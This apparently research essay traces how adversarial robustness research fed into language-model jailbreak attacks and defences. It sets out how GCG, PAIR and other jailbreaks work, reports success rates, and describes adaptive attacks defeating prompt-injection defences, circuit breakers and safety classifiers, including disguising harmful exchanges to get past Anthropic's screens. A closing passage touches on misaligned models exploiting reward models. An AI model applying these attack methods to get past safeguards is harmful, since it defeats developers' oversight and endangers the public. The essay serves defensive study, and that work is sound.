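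- Cihang Xie's group published a set of 1,000 training examples in 2025 for making reasoning models safer.
- Matthias Bethge co-wrote *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which found that language models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

Bethge's paper comes nearest to the strict definition, because developers increasingly use one model to check another, and the check will miss mistakes that both models make. But the paper is only one from a large group that mostly works on other subjects.

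Depending on what counts as alignment work, a funder could truthfully report that none of these groups took it up or that most of them did. The middle count seems to me the fairest description of their research directions, though it is not a count of work on misaligned models.

### Would they have moved without the grants?

Many robustness researchers who did not receive one of these grants also moved to language models. Carlini was working for Google when he wrote his 2023 paper on jailbreaks, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. Tom Goldstein, who led a DARPA robustness team, helped develop a method in 2023 for marking text so that others can tell a language model wrote it. Members of his group at the University of Maryland now list language models and AI safety among their interests. Robey also moved from pictures to chatbots in his thesis.

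These examples show that researchers could make the move without the foundation's money, but not how common it was, because they include only people who moved. A fairer comparison starts with a group that formed before the grants. The four researchers who broke 13 defences in 2020 are a convenient choice because they had similar skills and had just worked on the same project.

| Researcher | Funding named in 2020 | Later robustness grant | Main later subject |
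|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | Google | None | Security of language models |
| Tramèr | Swiss and US public funders, Open Philanthropy | None | Security of language models |
| Brendel | German government, US intelligence research agency | $590,000 | Vision models |
| Mądry | NSF, DARPA | $1,430,000 | Data attribution |

The two researchers who received large grants moved less towards language-model safety than the two who did not. Tramèr had also benefited from Open Philanthropy's 2018 gift to Stanford. Four people are far too few to show that the grants held anyone back, but the comparison gives no sign that the grants pushed researchers towards work on chatbots.

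The timing also points to the technology as a cause. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the best-known jailbreak papers from Kolter's and Carlini's groups followed within a year. Language models had become important products, and anyone could test an attack on them. Before ChatGPT, Carlini, Tramèr, Song and others had shown that an attacker could extract memorised training text from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That work concerned privacy, but like the jailbreak research, it involved looking for a model's worst behaviour.

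The grants could still have helped people who were going to change research topics anyway. For example, Kolter's three years of funding may have let his students switch without waiting for a new public award. To test this, one would have to compare how quickly similar groups changed direction and which funds they used to pay their students at the time.

Mądry's job at OpenAI also doesn't clearly reflect the foundation's influence. He had known people in alignment long before the grant. His prize-winning 2011 paper on network algorithms was co-written with Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent alignment researcher. By 2023 Mądry was also one of the best-known experts on unreliable AI and was advising on policy, so he would have been an obvious candidate to run Preparedness whoever had funded his laboratory.

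## Did the attacks and testing methods carry over to language models?

The robustness field's testing methods carried over to language models better than its attacks did. Gradient search, the standard way to fool image classifiers, led to the first automated jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots. But people and other language models soon found jailbreaks at least as well without it. Testing with adaptive attacks has exposed weak chatbot defences, much as it exposed weak image defences in 2018 and 2020.

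### Why was text harder to attack than pictures?

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried two existing text attacks on language models. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase. The stronger attack, ARCA, worked in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but in at most 8% on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic language.

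ARCA's failure on Vicuna could mean that Vicuna's training had made it robust, or that the attack was too weak to find inputs that would have worked. After years of seeing image defences broken, people in the field had learned to suspect the attack first. To test ARCA, the researchers gave it problems that they knew had solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a particular rare word, then checked whether ARCA could find any input that did the same. ARCA solved 11% of these problems, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

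The methods used to attack image classifiers also worked on chatbots that accept pictures. Carlini's team started with a random picture and adjusted its pixels with projected gradient steps, the search that Mądry's group had used for adversarial training. Instead of aiming for a wrong label, the team aimed to make the chatbot begin its reply with chosen toxic text. The attack worked in every attempt on every open model the team tested, and it took only small changes to the picture.

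These results showed that some inputs could make the language models inside the chatbots give harmful replies. The team conjectured that a better text attack would find such inputs too.

### How did gradient search work on text?

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, confirmed the conjecture. Carlini and Nasr worked on both papers. The new attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, adds a short piece of text to a harmful request. It looks for the text s that solves

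$$\min_{s} \; -\log p\big(\text{agreeing opening} \mid \text{request},\, s\big)$$

where p is the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing to help. The attack aims only at the opening because a model that has started to agree usually goes on to give the help. This is close to the attacker's half of Mądry's formula, but without the limit ε.

The hard part is finding which text to add. If the added text has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts, and about 640,000 ways to change a single token in any one of them.

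One gradient calculation estimates the effect of each of the 640,000 changes. These estimates are unreliable for a change as large as replacing a token, so Zou's team used them only to make a shortlist, then tested some of the shortlisted changes on the model and kept the best.

An older method, AutoPrompt, also worked this way but considered only one position in the text at a time. GCG removed that restriction, which raised the success rate from 3% to 57% in a test that required Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to produce exact harmful sentences.

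The researchers also looked for a single text that would work with many requests. They built one using 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

GCG needs the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. Zou's team used open models to create its texts and then tried them on closed ones, relying on the transfer that Szegedy's group had found between image networks ten years earlier. The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each model tried to fulfill.

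| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One added text | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several texts | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The high rate for GPT-3.5 may overstate how well such attacks transfer in general. Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's replies, and image research had shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and one trained to imitate it. The team also found that the texts transferred worse when the search ran too long, probably because they came to depend on quirks of the open models.

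Later tests support this caution. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested GCG texts built on Vicuna against other models. The texts worked on 57% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 4% of those to a newer version of GPT-4 and none of those to the two Claude models.

Manual work also still helped. One member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which GCG had failed with GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

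### Did the grants pay for this?

Neither paper lists Open Philanthropy as a funder, although Kolter co-wrote the GCG paper and Schmidt co-wrote the earlier one. The GCG paper credits DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Office and the NSF. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, supplied computing power. The earlier paper names no funder, and seven of its 11 researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

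The best-known automated jailbreak came out of work that the US military and the NSF were already funding, though Kolter's grant could have helped his group in ways that the note leaves out.

### Persuasion instead of gradients

Many of the best-known early jailbreaks did not draw on image research. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of online forums wrote them by hand, often asking the chatbot to play a character who ignores the rules. These users worked by trial and error, without mathematics or access to the model's weights.

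Chao's team automated this approach with a method called PAIR, in which one language model writes requests in ordinary language to get harmful replies from another. A judge program checks whether each reply is harmful, and the attacking model uses the result to improve its next request. Robey had previously worked on image robustness, but the team modelled PAIR on social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on people.

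The team compared PAIR with GCG and ten popular human-written templates on 100 harmful requests. The template figures are averages across all ten. GCG has figures only for the two open models because it could not attack the others directly.

| Target | PAIR | GCG | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | – | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | – | 3% |
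| Claude 1 | 3% | – | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | 0% |
| Gemini | 73% | – | 17% |

PAIR also needed far less computation. It sent the target model at most 90 messages per request, while GCG ran the model about 256,000 times. On Vicuna, PAIR took 34 seconds on average and GCG took 1.8 hours.

PAIR's requests also transferred better than GCG's texts to most models. PAIR requests that had worked on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG's texts. Chao's team thought this was because models learn from similar data and so share weaknesses that ordinary language exploits.

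The templates are a poor measure of what human attackers can do, since nobody adapted them when they failed. GCG's reported success rate also depends heavily on the test. Zou's team reported 84% on Llama 2 and Chao's team reported 2%, but they used different requests, settings and judges.

Chao's team chose its judge to avoid false alarms. When checked against the majority view of three experts, the judge counted 7% of harmless replies as jailbreaks but missed 47% of the real ones. The true success rates could therefore be considerably higher than those in the table.

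### Which kinds of attack are common now?

Optimisation is now one of several ways to attack language models. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 34 jailbreak methods published since 2023. Nine rely mainly on gradients or on the probabilities a model gives to words, and are the most closely related to image attacks. Eight use strategies that people designed, such as a misleading scenario, and six have a language model write the attack, as PAIR does. The other 11 include attacks that build up over a long conversation and ones that exploit a model's weakness in particular languages or codes.

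The catalogue also gives the year of each attack:

| Year | Attacks listed | Based on gradients or probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 2 |
| 2024 | 17 | 6 |
| 2025 | 8 | 1 |

This suggests that researchers lost some interest in optimisation after 2024, though the numbers are small and the survey covers only selected methods. One likely reason is that six of the nine optimisation attacks need the target's weights, while all 25 of the others need only the ability to send the model messages. Xu's team also points out that optimisation takes a lot of computation. But gradients and probabilities give the attacker much more information than a refusal does, which helps to explain why researchers still use them.

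### What did the robustness field contribute to testing?

Image researchers could compare results because they used the same pictures and the same limit on how much an attack could change them. AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests from Zou's team, was a step towards making jailbreak results comparable too. But Tseng and colleagues note that it covers only five types of crime and has more than 20 requests about bombs, some nearly identical.

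Two benchmarks from 2024 are more systematic. HarmBench has 510 harmful requests and tests 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026). JailbreakBench is smaller, with ten requests in each of ten categories. It measures how often an attack works and how many queries it needs, according to Robey's thesis.

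JailbreakBench came largely from people who had worked on image robustness. Five of the eight researchers who created RobustBench, the leaderboard for image classifiers, also helped create JailbreakBench: Croce, Andriushchenko, Sehwag, Debenedetti and Flammarion. Florian Tramèr, who had benefited from Open Philanthropy's 2018 gift to Stanford, worked on it too.

Even with a shared list of requests, researchers must still decide which replies are harmful. Niloy and Rahaman found how easily this can go wrong when they tested seven open models in November 2026. One of their two judges was a simple program that searched for phrases typical of a refusal. By its count, their attacks succeeded in 16.8% of attempts on Llama 3 and 40.8% on Llama 3.1, which made the newer model look much more vulnerable.

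Most of the difference arose because the program recognised refusals with straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so it counted dozens of Llama 3.1's refusals as successful attacks. With the other judge, a language model, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The researchers had not yet checked that judge against human ratings either.

Xu's team also criticises reporting only a success rate. Two attacks with the same rate may exploit different weaknesses, and an attack that worked once may fail when repeated.

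### Twelve defences re-tested

The field's most valuable contribution to language model research was probably its insistence on adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the specific defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the 12.

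| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% for one, 100% for two |
| Filters that look for attacks | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| Hidden checks that the attacker doesn't know about | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

For example, a standard set of prompt injections had succeeded in only 2% of cases against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, but attacks by Nasr's team succeeded in 96%.

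The original tests had been too easy. Many researchers had tested their defences only against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, which developers may already have trained their models to refuse. Others had run a general attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr's team considered this testing worse than that of image defences ten years earlier.

Results for one defence, MELON, give a rough idea of how much adapting an attack can raise its success rate. The attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about how MELON worked, and in 95% when the attacker knew its design. MELON was evidently weak in both cases, though it looked somewhat stronger when its design was hidden.

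The team used four kinds of attack. The first, gradient search, had a 96% success rate against a defence that adds instructions to the prompt, but the team still considered it unreliable for text. In the next two, language models wrote and improved the attacks. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants.

On a selection of the tests, the contestants found a successful attack in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. The comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of them were trying and only one had to succeed. Even so, the result would have been surprising in image research, where a simple program could fool a classifier far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues argue that images were the exception. In most of computer security, experts find the best attacks themselves and use programs to help.

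The study's team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had both helped to break 13 image defences in 2020. David Wagner, one of the grant recipients, had co-invented two of the 12 defences, Meta SecAlign and StruQ. Chawin Sitawarin, who also co-invented StruQ, was on the team that broke it.

The results don't show which of the 12 defences is best, because Nasr's team tested them on different tasks. They also don't show how much computing power a successful attack needs, since the team deliberately gave the attacker plenty. The team chose the defences to cover a range of methods, so others might do better. It accepts that filters can still be useful against casual attackers.

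### Is the field repeating its mistakes?

Some robustness researchers doubt that their field was a good model. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that robustness research made little measurable progress in a decade because researchers pursued better benchmark scores without testing their defences properly. Later tests broke more than 50 published defences. They fear that research on language models will repeat these mistakes, with more at stake.

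They also point out that researchers can no longer rely on one of the old checks for a faulty test, which was to see whether an attack succeeds when there is no limit on the changes it can make. Attacks on chatbots are already unlimited, yet automated ones often fail even against undefended models. Researchers therefore can't tell from a failed attack whether the model is robust or the attack is weak, which is the problem Carlini's team ran into with Vicuna.

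Their remedy is to separate the search for attacks from the question of what is harmful. For instance, a researcher could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. The attacker's goal is then known to be achievable, and anyone can check whether the attack worked. Carlini's team similarly tested ARCA on problems with known solutions.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to simpler tests. Image research already had a simple, measurable problem, but networks that resisted small changes to pixels could still fail when the colours or the weather in a picture changed. Similarly, people have jailbroken most leading chatbots just by rephrasing requests, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. Simpler tests would probably lead to better search methods, but they could again draw researchers' attention away from what real attackers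 do.

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, are more pessimistic. They argue that problems in this field have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. They examine six research areas, from jailbreaks to removing knowledge from a model, and find most of the same difficulties in nearly all of them.

One of their points counts especially against reusing adversarial training, which needs a strong attack that can run automatically at every training step. If the best attacks on chatbots come from human experts, a developer can't run them millions of times, so the model trains against weaker attacks than it will face.

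They also see new ways for an evaluation to mislead. If a defence uses a filter that resembles the judge, both will miss the same harmful replies and the defence will score almost perfectly. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, and usefulness is difficult to measure when people use chatbots for almost anything. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result. After Zou's team published GCG, some closed models became resistant to the texts it produced, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the known attack.

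Zou and colleagues had been more positive about the lack of a limit on changes, because it means researchers don't have to define which changes preserve a text's meaning. But it doesn't help them decide whether a reply is harmful.

Schwinn's team also expected that independent researchers, who had broken image defences in large numbers, would rarely do the same with chatbot defences because the attacks required too much computing power and human effort. Eight months later, Nasr's team broke 12 in a single study, but the team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose resources university groups may find hard to match.

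## Did the defences carry over to language models?

Researchers have adapted the two main defences against image attacks, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, to language models. Both make a model much harder to jailbreak with standard attacks, but some attacks still work. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, Anthropic relies heavily on separate classifiers that screen the conversation, which are based less on image research.

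### Adversarial training on text

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced an adversarial training method called R2D2 along with the benchmark. The attacker is GCG, the gradient search for text that makes a model agree to a harmful request. Training went as follows:

1. Keep a pool of 180 attack texts, each aimed at a particular harmful reply.
2. Pick eight at random and improve each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
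3. Adjust the model's weights so that these texts become less likely to produce the harmful replies and more likely to produce a refusal.
4. In the same update, train the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.
5. Repeat 500 times, starting a fifth of the pool afresh after every 50 updates.

Mądry's group ran the same loop on images, and the trick of reusing old attacks also came from image research. Reuse made the training practical. GCG took 20 minutes on a powerful chip to build one attack, so building all 4,000 from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 chip-hours. With reuse, the whole training took 128 chip-hours (16 hours on eight chips).

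GCG then succeeded in 5.9% of test cases, compared with 31.8% against a Llama 2 model of the same size. But R2D2 helped much less against attacks that don't resemble GCG. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) later reported success rates against R2D2 of 7.8% for GCG and 59.9% for PAIR, in which a second language model writes persuasive requests.

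*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) also found that the model refused the request "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb if the user asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, so it had partly learned to refuse blunt commands, whether or not they were harmful. An image classifier makes the same kind of mistake when it recognises cows by the grass around them.

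Mazeika and colleagues point out that adversarial training on images teaches a network to give the same answer to all pictures near the original, while on text the aim is to stop the model from producing certain replies whatever the input. The training loop carries over, but it has to cover far more inputs.

### Attacks on the numbers inside a model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so someone who could edit them directly would be in nearly the same position as an image attacker, with useful gradients and a budget ε. Xhonneux and colleagues used such attacks for training. In simplified form, they solved

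$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x+\delta) + \log p_\theta(\text{harmful reply} \mid x+\delta)\big]$$

Here x is the embeddings of a harmful request, θ is the model's weights, and δ is the change to those embeddings, within ε for each token, that makes the harmful reply most likely. The first term rewards the model for refusing under attack, and the second penalises it for helping. Training also included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

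Each attack took ten steps. R2D2 needed about 128 times as much computation per attack and at least 299 times as much for the whole training run. With the ten-step attack, a single weight update took 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes.

Users cannot type these altered embeddings, because they fall between real words, so the method is useful only if resistance to them carries over to attacks written in real text. To a large extent it did. In a test of only 40 requests, PAIR succeeded with 4 on one model after this training, compared with 16 on a similar model trained with R2D2. Two of the other models remained highly vulnerable to PAIR. Repeating the fine-tuning on one model without the attacks did not make it more robust, so the gain came from the attacks.

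The familiar trade-off also returned, as a larger ε made the model more robust but less capable, and at the extreme the model was useless despite being robust. The team's funding note lists Canadian, German and European Union sources, but not Open Philanthropy.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper. They changed the numbers that the model computes at four of its later stages, using the projected gradient search from image research. Their reasoning was that a model represents more abstract ideas at these stages, so one change there might stand in for many different jailbreaks. They tested the method on Llama 3, in combination with attacks on the embeddings:

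| Attack | Original model | Extra refusal training | Refusal training under internal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Extra refusal training without internal attacks produced much of the improvement, but it seems to have made the model slightly more vulnerable to PAIR. The full method lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, it used about a thirty-sixth as much chip time as R2D2.

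These results come from standard attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. The team still found jailbreaks by hand, though it described this as relatively difficult. It also warned that its automated judge sometimes counted harmless replies as successful attacks, so the true success rates may be lower than those in the table.

### Randomised smoothing for chatbots

The clearest case of descent from image research is SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) based on randomised smoothing. Kolter, who had helped prove the guarantee for that method on images, later sat on the committee for Robey's doctorate. SmoothLLM works on any chatbot without retraining it:

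1. Make several copies of the user's message.
2. Change a random share of the characters in each copy, for example 10%.
3. Run the chatbot on every copy and check whether each reply is harmful.
4. Return a reply that agrees with the majority.

This works because the texts GCG produces are fragile. Replacing a tenth of their characters at random makes nearly all of them fail, while a chatbot can usually still understand an ordinary message with typing errors.

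Suppose a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α. With N copies, and ties counted as safe, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Voting strengthens a defence that already works more than half the time. If α is 80%, ten copies raise the protection to 99.4%, but if α is 30%, they lower it to 15%, because the majority is then usually wrong.

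The guarantee is much weaker than the one for images, which covers every possible change up to a certain size. Robey and colleagues had to assume that an attack stops working once at least a given number of its characters change. That is roughly true of GCG's gibberish, but a persuasive request in plain English can still work with many typos.

The results fit this explanation. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. A much simpler defence, which rejects messages that don't look like normal language, also nearly eliminated GCG's successes, but across four models it reduced PAIR's success rate by only 32%, compared with 60% for SmoothLLM.

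The defence runs the chatbot once for every altered copy of a message, usually up to 20 times, whereas smoothing an image classifier can take hundreds or thousands of runs. It also reduces accuracy. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The team also tried a variant that treats a message as an attack only if every altered copy produces a harmful reply, and otherwise answers the original message. This variant did as well as the undefended chatbot on a test of following instructions, and the team reported similar robustness to GCG and PAIR.

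Robey's team tested SmoothLLM with adaptive attacks, which it built against a simplified version of the defence that had usable gradients. These worked no better than ordinary attacks. This is some evidence that the defence is strong, but in image research the inventors of a defence had often tested it with attacks that were too weak.

Researchers are still developing smoothing defences. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of such defences in general and reports that its own version resists both established and adaptive attacks.

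### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as an alternative to adversarial training. Adversarial training is meant to fix weaknesses one at a time, and new attacks exploit others. Circuit breakers instead target the model's internal activity as it writes a harmful reply, and that activity should be similar whichever attack is used.

The team started with two identical copies of a model, kept one fixed and trained the other to minimise

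$$c_s \,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big) + c_r \,\lVert b - b' \rVert$$

Here h and h′ are the internal numbers that the fixed and trained copies produce on harmful text, and b and b′ are the ones they produce on harmless text. The cosine is 1 when h and h′ point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Minimising the first term scrambles the trained copy's processing of harmful text, so that it breaks off or writes nonsense. The second term keeps its processing of harmless text as it was. During training, the weight c_s falls and c_r rises, which shifts the emphasis from breaking harmful replies to preserving useful ones.

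Across ten test conditions, the average attack success rate on Llama 3 fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. On Mistral, another open model, it fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, while a related model trained with R2D2 averaged 31.7%. Neither Llama 3 nor Mistral lost much ability, and Llama 3's score on a ten-point conversation test went from 8.05 to 8.00.

The method drew more on research into controlling and erasing what models represent than on image defences. Its main links to robustness research were the team, which included Kolter and Andriushchenko, and the attacks used to test the models, which were GCG and projected gradient attacks on images. Kolter took part as an adviser to his company, Gray Swan AI.

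A month after the claim of strong robustness, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that a few simple changes to the attack on embeddings made it succeed every time. This attack needs the model's weights, and Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not apply to someone who can only type messages. In 2025, however, Nasr and colleagues also succeeded every time, using ordinary text.

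### Keeping instructions apart from data

David Wagner's group at Berkeley worked on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes for its user. The model receives the user's request and that material as one stream of text, so it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's.

*StruQ* (2024) separates the request from the data. A program puts them into different slots before they reach the model, which is trained to obey only the request. This separation is an old principle of computer security and did not come from research on image classifiers. In the original tests, the method stopped a wide range of human-written prompt injections, including adaptive ones, and made automated searches for injections less successful, without making the model much less useful.

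StruQ and Meta SecAlign both failed in the later tests by Nasr and colleagues. Many of the successful attacks imitated the trusted instructions that the models had learned to follow.

StruQ, SecAlign and circuit breakers all trained on examples collected or generated beforehand. Nasr and colleagues saw a lesson for these defences in image research, where training against a fixed set of attacks had failed and only training that built new attacks against the model as it changed had given real robustness. R2D2 and latent adversarial training build new attacks in this way, but neither was among the 12 defences in the study, so it is still unclear how well they would withstand attackers as strong as the ones it used.

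### Refusal training and screening

The most common protection is refusal training, which trains a chatbot on examples or ratings that favour declining harmful requests. How well it works varies a lot. Mazeika and colleagues found that robustness differed greatly between model families but was not linked to model size within a family. The developer's training data and methods apparently mattered more than size.

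Refusal training may be weak because it suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work that compares fine-tuning to putting a wrapper around a model whose knowledge stays the same. On this view, a jailbreak only has to get past the wrapper to reach those abilities.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) put the protection outside the chatbot. A team at Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. The team had a language model use the list to generate harmful and harmless conversations, then translate and rephrase them and add known jailbreaks. The team then trained one classifier to check the user's messages and another to check the chatbot's reply. The second updates its score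 after every token and can stop a reply partway through.

The method includes some adversarial training, because a language model also generated new attacks for the classifiers to learn from. It resembles Redwood Research's filter for violent stories, except that language models did much of the work that Redwood paid people to do.

Catherine Olsson, who investigated at least eight of the robustness grants for Open Philanthropy, co-authored the Anthropic paper.

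Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

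In one report that at first looked like a successful attack, the classifier had worked, but a fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier triggered.

The early version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use. A later version refused an extra 0.38% of real user traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. The team tested the later version automatically, on jailbreaks kept out of the training data. The chatbot refused 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers.

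### How long does a universal jailbreak take now?

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers had found ways around this design. Because each classifier saw only one side of the conversation, attackers could disguise a harmful exchange by making each side look harmless on its own.

Disguises of this kind also made the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduces capability even less.

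The team responded with a classifier that reads each reply together with the message that prompted it. Using this classifier alone took a lot of compute, so the team then put a check that needs less compute in front of it. In the final version, that check is a linear probe, which multiplies numbers the chatbot has already computed by fixed weights and adds up the results, much as the toy cat-or-dog classifier does with pixels. An attacker who could set those numbers directly would easily defeat the probe, but a user can influence them only through text.

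The probe takes almost no compute to run. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined their scores. The two tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught more than either did alone.

The table compares the versions. Here, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

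| Version | Relative computing cost | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for each side | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running a chatbot, the final one would add less than 1%. That improvement is much clearer than the fall in the number of jailbreaks. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final version may well be more robust, but one successful jailbreak is too little evidence to be sure. The versions also protected different chatbots, and the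 team changed the questions and the rewards partway through.

The times attackers needed are similarly rough. Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the first version in the table were universal, and took an average of 27 hours each by the attackers' own estimates. The only universal jailbreak against the second version took 100 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreaks against the last two versions, although experts working outside the reward programme broke the third with considerable effort and automated tools. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious jailbreak, which was not universal and took 30 hours.

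For comparison, PAIR took about half a minute per request against the weakly protected Vicuna in 2023, though jailbreaking a single request is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. Still, the gap suggests that on the best-protected subjects, an expert now needs days to find something that an amateur with a program could once come close to in minutes.

These results look much better than those for the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, partly because the two teams counted different things as success. Nasr's team needed one harmful result at a time, while Anthropic's attackers needed detailed answers to most of a set of questions. Nasr's automated attacks also used the filters' confidence scores, which make it easier to search for an input that gets through. Three of the four filters were also small models that read text without the surrounding conversation.

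### How much of this came from image research?

The answer differs between published research and deployed protection. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning, a category that includes adversarial training, is one of the most common approaches among published defences. Adversarial training adds almost no computation to each reply, but developers must repeat it for every new model.

Screening produces most of the measured refusals of weapons questions. In Anthropic's automated test, the chatbot's own training accounted for 14 percentage points of the refusals and the classifiers for about 81 more. Anthropic used the final system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI also screens in two steps, according to Cunningham and colleagues, starting with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology. The published tests of Anthropic's system cover the classifiers, so they don't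 show how much more protection a developer gains by watching for repeated attempts and closing accounts.

Image research contributed some of the thinking behind these systems. Anthropic's team cites Carlini's 2019 guide on how attackers adapt to each new defence, and it paid outsiders to attack its classifiers this way before trusting its results. But the classifiers use no perturbation budget and offer no guarantee. Their training depends mainly on language models' ability to write realistic examples from a list of rules, an ability that came from general progress in AI.

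Adversarial training may matter more outside the few subjects that the classifiers cover, where protection depends more on the chatbot's own refusals. It could also strengthen the systems that the classifiers screen. Cunningham and colleagues list training the chatbot itself to resist disguised requests as future work.

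## Does robustness research help against misaligned models?

Robustness research has done more to show how alignment methods can fail than to prevent those failures. A chatbot that resists every jailbreak may still have the wrong goals. When the model itself is the adversary, the systems that train and check it have to withstand its attacks. Researchers have found exploitable errors in reward models, filters and even superhuman game programs, and adversarial training has removed only some of them.

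### When training rewards exploitation

FAR.AI made the fullest case that alignment depends on robustness in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by Adam Gleave, the former Open Philanthropy fellow, and Euan McLean. The argument has four steps:

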